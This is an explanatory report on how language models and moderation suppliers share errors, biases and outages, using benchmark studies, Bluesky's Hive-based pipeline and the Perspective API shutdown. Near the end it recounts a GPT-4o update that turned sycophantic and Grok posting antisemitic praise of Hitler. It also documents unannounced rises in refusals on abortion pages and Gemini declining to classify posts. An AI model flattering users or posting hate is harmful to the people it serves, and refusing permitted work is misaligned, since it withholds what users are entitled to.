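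Knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to which models will differ. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini with a correlation of 0.60. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure the difference directly. They compressed pairs of answers together, as a zip program would, to see how much structure they shared beyond their length and mix of characters. Among 38 models, those whose answers shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for sharing less structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but a platform could run the test without knowing how a vendor built its model.

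Adding more models soon stops helping. With k models and an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, were worth 2.2, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth four to six votes on the same items.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

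Correlations between pairs of models can also fail to show how often every model is wrong at once. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three might be wrong together on one quarter of the questions, with each model failing alone on a different quarter. Or each of the three pairs might fail together on a different quarter, with every model right on the last quarter, so that all three are never wrong together.

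Chen found that models all fail on the same question more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In a larger test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Multiple-choice tests may hide these shared failures, because with enough models one is likely to guess right. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

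### Three forecasters that are nearly one

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of events in 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula for independent votes, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but removing 154 questions suspected of this barely changed the result.

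These correlations are less alarming than they look, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so the same outcome enters both models' errors. If half the events happened, two forecasters who ignored the question and each named a random number between 30% and 70% would have errors with a correlation of about 0.95. Spiro compares the models with people, whose errors usually had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared bias.

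Spiro then looked for signs that this bias had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers the models would later give. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the models, and may be less inclined than most people to copy them.

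Spiro suggests that the models may instead have learned human biases from their training text. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is based on only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions.

### How much comes from the test itself

Some agreement between models could come from the format of multiple-choice tests. Models often favour certain answer letters, regardless of the content of the options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options on 48 science questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is too small to be sure of the size of the drop. Both GPT-4.1 mini and the larger GPT-4.1 picked D only about 15% of the time.

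In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if they lacked the same piece of knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was tied to the letter of the correct answer rather than to the question. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali counted only questions that a model got right in all four positions, little pattern remained beyond differences in skill, and what remained came mostly from a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

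This is a good reason to distrust patterns in right and wrong answers, but Ali did not test how often models choose the same wrong option. A mild letter preference explains little of that agreement. If two models avoided D as GPT-4.1 does and otherwise guessed at random, they would choose the same wrong option on about 35% of the questions they both missed, compared with 33% without the preference and 60% on Helm.

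Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions, using a baseline that keeps each model's letter preferences:

| Claude model | Questions it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from letter preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

With only 12 questions, the result for Opus could be due to chance. Faulty answer keys may raise the figures in all three rows. On one question the key gives B, but all four models answered D.

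Models also tend to make similar errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than models from different families. Asking a different model was therefore much better than asking the same one twice, but 30 different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

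### Possible causes

Spiro suggests three causes: companies train on much of the same web text, they tune their models with similar human feedback, and nearly all of them use the same basic design, the transformer. None of these studies trained models that differed in only one of these respects, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. Among models on Hugging Face, the effect of architecture may partly be an effect of shared weights, since many are adapted copies of others. The census experiment by Bommasani and colleagues offers some evidence on training data, since separately collected samples gave little variety once they were large.

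Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in the extended abstract *Generative AI Governance*, study a situation closer to that of platforms that adapt the same model. They had 1.17 million job applications to eight US firms, including 65,000 from about 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at several of the firms. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 for each firm on that firm's own hiring records. The copies were about as accurate as simpler models, but unlike those, they tended to wrongly reject the same people, meaning applicants whom the firms had called back. This preliminary result suggests that training on a company's own data doesn't remove what the copies have in common, though the abstract gives no figure for the overlap.

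### From quizzes to posts

Platforms' errors could overlap less than these tests suggest, because each platform writes its own rules. One may be right to remove a post that another is right to keep, whereas an exam question has the same correct answer for every model.

The measure that Kim and colleagues used would also be useless to a platform whose filters only keep or remove posts, because two such filters always agree when both are wrong. The platform would need to know how often both are wrong. That depends on the filters' error rates on real posts, most of which are probably much easier to judge than a graduate-level science question.

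Unlike most people who write exam questions, spammers are trying to make the model get the answer wrong, and they can keep rewording a post until it gets through. A low overlap in mistakes on ordinary posts would not be very reassuring if wording that gets past one company's model also tends to get past another's.

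## Content moderation: shared classifiers and shared vendors

A platform rarely relies on one model to moderate a post. It can compare the post with known illegal files, run a classifier on it, give it to a language model along with the platform's written rules, send it to a human reviewer, and consider an appeal if the author objects. Large platforms build most of these checks themselves, while smaller ones rent or download them, so two platforms with quite different rules can use the same supplier.

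### The pipeline, step by step

**Known illegal files.** Software converts each uploaded image or video into a hash, a string of digits that identifies it, and checks it against a list of hashes of known illegal files. Platforms share these lists so that each company doesn't have to find and view the same child abuse images. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children supplies hashes of such images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database for terrorist material. Large platforms add their own lists, and small ones can download matching software such as HMA, which the non-profit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) promotes. If a harmless picture is added to a shared list by mistake, every platform that uses the list and removes matches automatically will remove the picture, even if their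 other filters differ.

Platforms need classifiers to assess new material, which has no hash on any list. Meta and X run their own. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, pays a company called Hive to score images. Hive returns 128 scores for each image, and Bluesky's software, Automod, uses fixed rules to convert some of them into labels.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) studies 10.6 million published labels that Bluesky put on posts in 2025. The five categories that rely mainly on Hive made up 93% of these labels, and half of the labels in each of these categories arrived within about ten seconds of the post. If Hive stopped responding, Bluesky would immediately lose the source of most of its labels.

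Platforms can moderate text with OpenAI's free moderation endpoint or a paid service from a cloud company. Perspective API, a free service that Google's sister company Jigsaw is now closing, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Its users included the New York Times and Vox Media, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025).

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy behind the labels. A newer kind of model takes the policy and the post together and returns a decision with its reasoning, so a platform can change its rules by editing the text, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one that anyone can download. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the new model is too slow and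 expensive to run on all content. For its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that a reasoning model should examine.

On Bluesky, people decide whether posts are rude, intolerant or threatening, and half of these labels take more than a week. Reviewers mostly look at posts that users report or software flags, so they do little to correct a classifier's misses. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues judged 27 to be harmful. Bluesky had caught six of the ten that were of kinds it labels automatically, and none of the other 17.

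A platform could also send reviewers the cases where its model is least confident. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this with two models that return a probability instead of written text. One model's confidence helped separate right decisions from wrong ones in several tests, though it was not always well calibrated. The other model's confidence was less useful.

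Large platforms run their own appeals, and users in the European Union can also go to independent bodies. In one period, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases from platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with about 65% of removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so these figures are weak evidence of overall error rates. But a body that hears cases from several platforms is well placed to notice when those platforms make the same mistake.

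### Who uses which parts

The non-profit ROOST has become a common source of free tools. It launched with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. Its Osprey software applies a platform's rules to a stream of events, such as new posts and sign-ups. Discord built Osprey and gave it away, and Bluesky and Matrix now use it too, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey v1.0*. On Bluesky it processes over 45 million events a day. A small team called Kyodo uses Coop, ROOST's dashboard for human reviewers. Bluesky uses Coop too, as Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry* notes. Platforms that use ROOST's tools have more than 360 million users between them, according to Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety*.

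| Component | What platforms share | Known users | If the supplier disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash databases | A list | Many large platforms | Old entries would still work, but no new ones would arrive |
| Hive | A live service | Bluesky | New scores would stop |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A live service | OpenAI's own products; others mostly undisclosed | New scores would stop |
| Llama Guard, from Meta | A downloadable model | Mostly undisclosed | Copies would keep running |
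| gpt-oss-safeguard | A downloadable model | Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro tested it; live use undisclosed | Copies would keep running |
| Osprey and Coop | Downloadable code | Bluesky (both), Discord and Matrix (Osprey), Kyodo (Coop) | Copies would keep running |

ROOST's *Trust & Safety Across the Fediverse* (2026) explains that the organization does not run moderation services itself. If ROOST's servers failed, Discord and Bluesky could keep using Osprey. A bug in a new version of Osprey could still reach both platforms, but only after each had installed that version.

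Much is unknown about which suppliers platforms use, because platforms seldom have to name them. Hartmann and colleagues found no systematic research on how widely platforms use commercial moderation services. EU law does require platforms to file a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. In 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Online shops probably account for much of that total, since unsafe or prohibited products were among the most common reasons given.

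The statements record whether a decision was automated, but not whose model made it. Even the information about automation can be unreliable. *Trading nuance for scale?* cites 2023 studies which found that X reported only manual decisions in its statements, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. Some platforms still black out key moderation figures in their EU reports, according to an analysis summarized by PYMNTS. Someone whose post disappears from two networks on the same day therefore has little chance of finding out whether one vendor was responsible for both removals.

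### Can general-purpose models do better?

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared Bluesky's moderation system with twelve general-purpose models that read text and images. The test, ModerationBench, has 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and posts from organizations such as universities and news outlets. Two researchers judged every post by Bluesky's rules, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

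Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right 97.3% of the time. The researchers used F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful posts that get flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. On the random posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's system had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.12, for an F1 of 0.22.

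These scores are based on very few harmful posts. They are consistent with Gemini catching 16 of 24 and wrongly flagging 13 harmless posts, and Bluesky catching three and wrongly flagging none. Bluesky's F1 of 0.22 may also be too low. Majumdar and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that Bluesky had labelled six of the 1,000 random posts, and that people judged 27 harmful. If all six labels were right, as Singh and colleagues found in a sample with the same counts, recall would be 22% and F1 0.36. The model comparison probably left out some posts.

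Gemini would still come out ahead on F1, but that score may not balance false alarms against misses in a way that fits a platform's priorities. Bluesky's users wrote about 3.7 million posts a day in 2025. Thirteen false alarms per thousand would mean about 48,000 a day, which might be acceptable for warning labels but hardly for removals.

People judged 34.6% of the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones to be harmful. The researchers searched 40 million posts for the closest matches, so this figure describes the posts most likely to be misses and doesn't measure Bluesky as a whole. Gemini caught 87% of the harmful posts. Bluesky had missed all of them by definition, since the researchers chose only posts without labels.

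To find out why the automated system misses images, Singh and colleagues ran 336 unlabelled lookalikes through Hive and a public version of Automod's rules, which had reproduced 93% of Bluesky's labels on another set. The rules passed 289 of the images, and the researchers judged 36 of those to be harmful. Hive had given 22 of the harmful images a raised score that fell short of Bluesky's cut-off, and had given the other 14 high scores in categories that Bluesky's rules ignored. Another platform that uses Hive but sets its rules differently could have caught many of these images. So platforms that share a vendor do not always make the same mistakes, at least when the vendor supplies scores and leaves the decision to its customers.

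Replacing Hive with a general model would also change what Bluesky depends on. It cost about $41, or roughly a cent per post, to judge the whole benchmark with Gemini and the full policy. At that rate, Bluesky would pay nearly $14 million a year, while a forum with 1,000 posts a day would pay about $10 a day. The best open-weight models had an F1 of 0.52. One of them, Google's Gemma 4, judged 49 posts per minute, with text and images, on a single high-end chip, so Bluesky would need around 50 such chips for its average load and more at busy times. Bluesky could then keep its filter running without Hive or Google, but the filter might make the same decisions as those of other platforms that use Gemma.

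### How filters can agree and still be inconsistent

Choosing a different model might not change many of those decisions either. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 the full policy, their agreement on the posts that Bluesky had labelled was 0.78 by a measure called Gwet's AC1. It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

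Here pₐ is the share of posts that get the same label from both models, K is the number of possible labels, and πₖ is the share of posts given label k, averaged over the two models. An AC1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With the eleven labels in this test, pₑ is at most 1/11, so a score of 0.78 means the two models chose the same label for 78% to 80% of the posts.

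Audits of commercial filters, by contrast, have found large differences between them. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements that is half hateful and half harmless, Google's service and Jigsaw's Perspective API were about equally accurate, at 63% and 62%. But Google's service missed 36% of the hateful statements and flagged 39% of the harmless ones, while Perspective missed 75% and flagged 1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 39% of the statements. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* also found a large gap in performance between moderation models, and *xList-Hate* (2026) cites evidence that language models often disagree markedly about the same content.

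Much of the difference comes from the instructions. Gemma and Qwen were given the same policy, whereas each commercial service has its own categories and its own definition of hateful content. Majumdar and colleagues found that agreement between most pairs of models rose when they added detailed rules to the prompt. The posts matter too, because many of those that Bluesky had labelled were plainly sexual images, which are easier to agree about than veiled insults.

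The choice of measure can make the gap look larger still. Suppose two filters each flag three posts in a hundred, but only one post is on both lists. They agree on 96 posts, mostly because both leave harmless ones alone, and their AC1 is 0.96. Cohen's kappa, another common measure of agreement, is only 0.31 for the same pair, because its formula treats most agreement between filters that rarely flag anything as expected by chance. Counting only the five posts that at least one filter flagged, they agree on one in five.

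Filters can also disagree often and still fail on the same posts. Perspective missed so many of the hateful statements in ToxiGen that its misses could include every one that Google missed. In that case, adding Perspective as a second check would catch none of the statements Google missed. Agreement scores such as AC1 cannot show whether this is the case, because they count shared right answers along with shared mistakes.

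Some disagreements between models have no clear right answer. Two members of Majumdar's team each chose the better decision on the posts where Gemma and Qwen differed, and their agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.27). When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the reviewers agreed on the better decision in 40% of cases. A platform can use a second model to identify debatable posts, but it still has to decide what to do with them.

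### Groups and dialects that several filters misjudge

The five commercial services differed in how many mistakes they made, but they often made the same kinds. All of them tended to flag harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They relied heavily on words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which often appear in hateful posts but are not hateful themselves. When Hartmann and colleagues replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority in otherwise identical sentences, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score at every service, while terms for Latino people often lowered it.

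The services also wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate speech, because such replies often repeat the words they object to. In a sample of false alarms, the researchers linked 5% to 7% to dialect at four of the services, and 1% at Google's. African-American English was among the dialects affected. *Who Speaks Matters*, a 2024 study of four language models, likewise found that hints of a speaker's ethnicity or dialect could change whether a model classified the same statement as hateful.

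All five services were also poor at detecting hate expressed through stereotypes or hints, especially against disabled or LGBTQIA+ people. The same groups can therefore have their harmless posts removed and still see hateful ones.

These tests are from 2024, and some of the services have changed since. Hartmann and colleagues compared the services' error rates for each group but did not measure how often the services got the same posts wrong. Their results make shared failures likely but don't show how common they are.

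### One model, many rule books

Wisniak calls most platforms' reliance on a few foundation models a form of algorithmic monoculture, and expects it to spread bias and reduce the range of political views online. Users may also find it harder to get mistakes corrected, because responsibility is split between the platform and the model's developer.

The usual reply is that platforms can share a model without sharing rules. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls this "bring your own policy" and says organizations don't have to adopt OpenAI's standards to use gpt-oss-safeguard. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a shop could use the same model to find fake reviews.

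In ModerationBench, adding detailed rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, so the written policy clearly affects the result. But a detailed policy can only help if the model can recognize the content it describes.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested that ability on slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. Each of its 300 posts contained a racial slur for Black people, a homophobic slur or a misogynistic slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The study tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four built for moderation, including OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3, with Perspective API for comparison.

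None of them agreed reliably with the communities. Overall kappa scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance. For the racial slur, nearly every score was negative, and the best was 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

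Adding those definitions is similar to a platform writing its own policy. Adding them raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four of the systems and lowered it for two others. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which made it more likely to miss real abuse. The models' explanations also began to repeat the wording of the definitions, even when the models reached the opposite verdict.

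The test was harder for the models than for the annotators, who were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, an instruction missing from the models' basic prompt. A real platform often won't know who the author is, but it may have the rest of the conversation, which the models did not get. The sample is small, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, though ModerationBench did not compare results by group.

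Even so, the study shows a weakness in the reply to Wisniak. Different policies will lead to different decisions when platforms disagree about what to allow. But if two platforms want to protect reclaimed slurs and both use a model that can't recognize them, they will probably remove many of the same posts. Using another vendor might help, since the systems differed so much that Chance and Chang think the choice of vendor matters more than the stated policy. However, none of the systems handled the racial slur well.

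Some models also adapt poorly to a new policy. In ModerationBench, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.14 on random posts with its built-in rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's rules, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. Meta trained Llama Guard to screen chatbot conversations, so a poor result on social media posts is not surprising, but a platform that downloaded it as a ready-made filter would still have this problem.

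A platform that rents a model is also subject to the vendor's rules. Gemini refused to classify up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, while the open-weight models refused none. The refused posts would be the kind that a moderation system most needs to check, and every platform that rented Gemini would have to decide how to handle them.

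## When a supplier changes or withdraws a shared model

A company that supplies a model can change it without telling its customers, or stop offering it. Many publishers and researchers used Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, to score comments for abuse. Jigsaw has changed the model without telling users and will switch the service off on 31 December 2026.

### How Perspective became a standard

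A website sent Perspective a comment and got back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The website chose its own cut-off and could hold back any comment that scored above it.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for the popularity of Perspective API. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal posts. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw also published more about how it worked than most vendors do, and its connection to Google and early use by the New York Times gave it credibility. Vox Media and OpenWeb were also using it by the time it peaked at 500 million requests a day.

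Researchers also came to depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of them, used it to grade language models in 61, to measure how people talk online in 50, and to filter training text in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Once some well-known benchmarks relied on Perspective, anyone who wanted to compare new results with old ones had a reason to use it, even after its biases were widely known.

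Publishers are tied to it in a different way, because they have to choose their cut-off again if they switch. A score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm, and another company's 0.8 may mean something else.

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and that it won't offer direct migration support. It stopped taking requests for larger quotas in February 2026, so customers have had at least ten months to find a replacement. A site that hasn't switched by January will probably get errors instead of scores, and its filter will either let content through unchecked or block it, depending on how the site's programmers handled errors.

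Google closed another shared service this year, one unrelated to AI. Until 30 June 2026, other companies' apps could search Tenor, its library of animated GIFs, through an API. Kinghorn (2026) reports in *Google kills yet another API* that X, Discord, WhatsApp and Bluesky had to move to other suppliers, while Google's own products kept their access. Users complained that the replacements lacked some of their favourite GIFs. If a platform changed its comment filter, users would find it harder to notice that the new one held back different comments.

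### Silent retraining

Jigsaw also changed Perspective while it was running. It had good reason to, because people keep inventing new slurs and coded insults. But customers could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023. The number of prompts (the opening parts of the sentences) that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper gives this as a 49% drop, although the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

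The change would probably have been smaller on an ordinary website. The collection's creators took equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the old model's scale, so high-scoring text was much more common in the collection than it is on the web. Some of the high-scoring sentences must have scored high only because the old model misjudged them, and almost any retrained model would have given them lower scores. Still, a publisher that kept its cut-off at 0.5 would have started to let through comments that it used to hold back.

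Retraining also distorted comparisons. Helm, the Stanford leaderboard, used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. It scored each model's output once, when it added the model, so different versions of Perspective scored different models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output with one version, 13 models' results changed, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its output counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Most of the other changes were small, but Helm had been running for only about six months. A platform could be misled in the same way if it used a third service to judge two vendors' filters a few months apart.

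### One tool that labelled, filtered and graded

Developers used Perspective at several stages of building a language model. Some trained models on labels that came from its scores. Google and DeepMind reported using it to remove toxic text from training data, and many researchers used it to grade finished models.

The other stages can therefore miss an error made at one stage. An early version of Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, a mistake that Jigsaw itself published. A developer who filtered training text with that version would have removed many harmless sentences about being gay, and the resulting model would have had less chance to learn how gay people write. If the developer then graded the model with the same version, a model that avoided the subject would have scored better than one that discussed it normally, so trying to improve the score would have made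 the problem worse.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is mostly qualitative and that they have not measured its effect, which could be small. Suppose 2% of a training set is in a certain dialect, and a biased filter removes 10% of those sentences but only 2% of all others. The dialect's share falls to 1.84%. The effect would be much larger for a topic on which the filter removes most sentences.

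A publisher that switches from Perspective to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, may keep many of the same mistakes, because Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw had released. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a record, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models. Unless Jigsaw does, nobody outside the company will be able to score new text with Perspective after the shutdown, or find out why a website held back an old comment.

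### Changes in what language models refuse

A language model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that sends models the same requests every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and asked each model to repeat every page. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and its newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

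OpenAI had said GPT-5 would refuse less often, but it did not announce some other changes that Dai and colleagues found. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%.

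These percentages come from very few pages. The 20% for abortion represents two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". A model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, so Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 some of the pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had accepted that page in the regular checks.

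Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased. But they ran the repeats only after the rise, so it's unclear how often GPT-4.1 would have refused those pages a month earlier. The figures for Israel come from one request per page in each round. Both changes came while the subjects were in the news, as Texas was passing a bill on abortion pills and there were ceasefire talks over Gaza. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about whether the news had anything to do with the changes.

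A search engine that used GPT-4.1 to summarize web pages might have stopped answering some questions that September even though its staff had changed nothing. A rival that used GPT-5 would have seen a different pattern, so companies that share a vendor are not always affected by the same changes. But the test used requests for whole pages word for word, and a model that refuses those requests may still summarize the pages.

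### Three updates that went wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes this to several changes that had each looked harmless. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

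The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead, and did not announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

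xAI's failure in July was shorter and much more public. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around X's @grok bot brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The bot began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). If a thread already contained hate speech, the instructions made the bot likely to add more. It also replied in public, so anyone reading the thread could see the result.

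Anthropic's problems took about six weeks to fix. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Engineers introduced two more faults in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

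Anthropic's own tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic says user complaints led it to investigate but were confusing, because each fault had different symptoms and many people saw nothing wrong. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The faults were in how the model was served, not in its weights, and customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the other two faults. Two platforms that use the same model may therefore be unlikely to suffer the same serving fault if they get it through different companies.

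A platform that rents a model would have trouble detecting a fault that affects 0.8% of answers. Suppose it checks 1,000 answers a day and normally finds about 50 wrong. Even if every affected answer were wrong, the daily count would rise only to about 58, and chance moves the count by about seven on a typical day. The platform would need around ten days of checks to be confident that something had changed. If the fault affected 16% of answers, the count would rise to about 200 and the platform would know on the first day.

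Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026, when users complained for six weeks about its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The changes did not affect companies that called the model directly through the API.

### When governments step in

The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows it to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label on 25 September 2026, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

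The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The label doesn't stop a social network from using Claude, but it could affect one that also sells to the Pentagon, depending on how much of a contractor's other business the exclusion covers.

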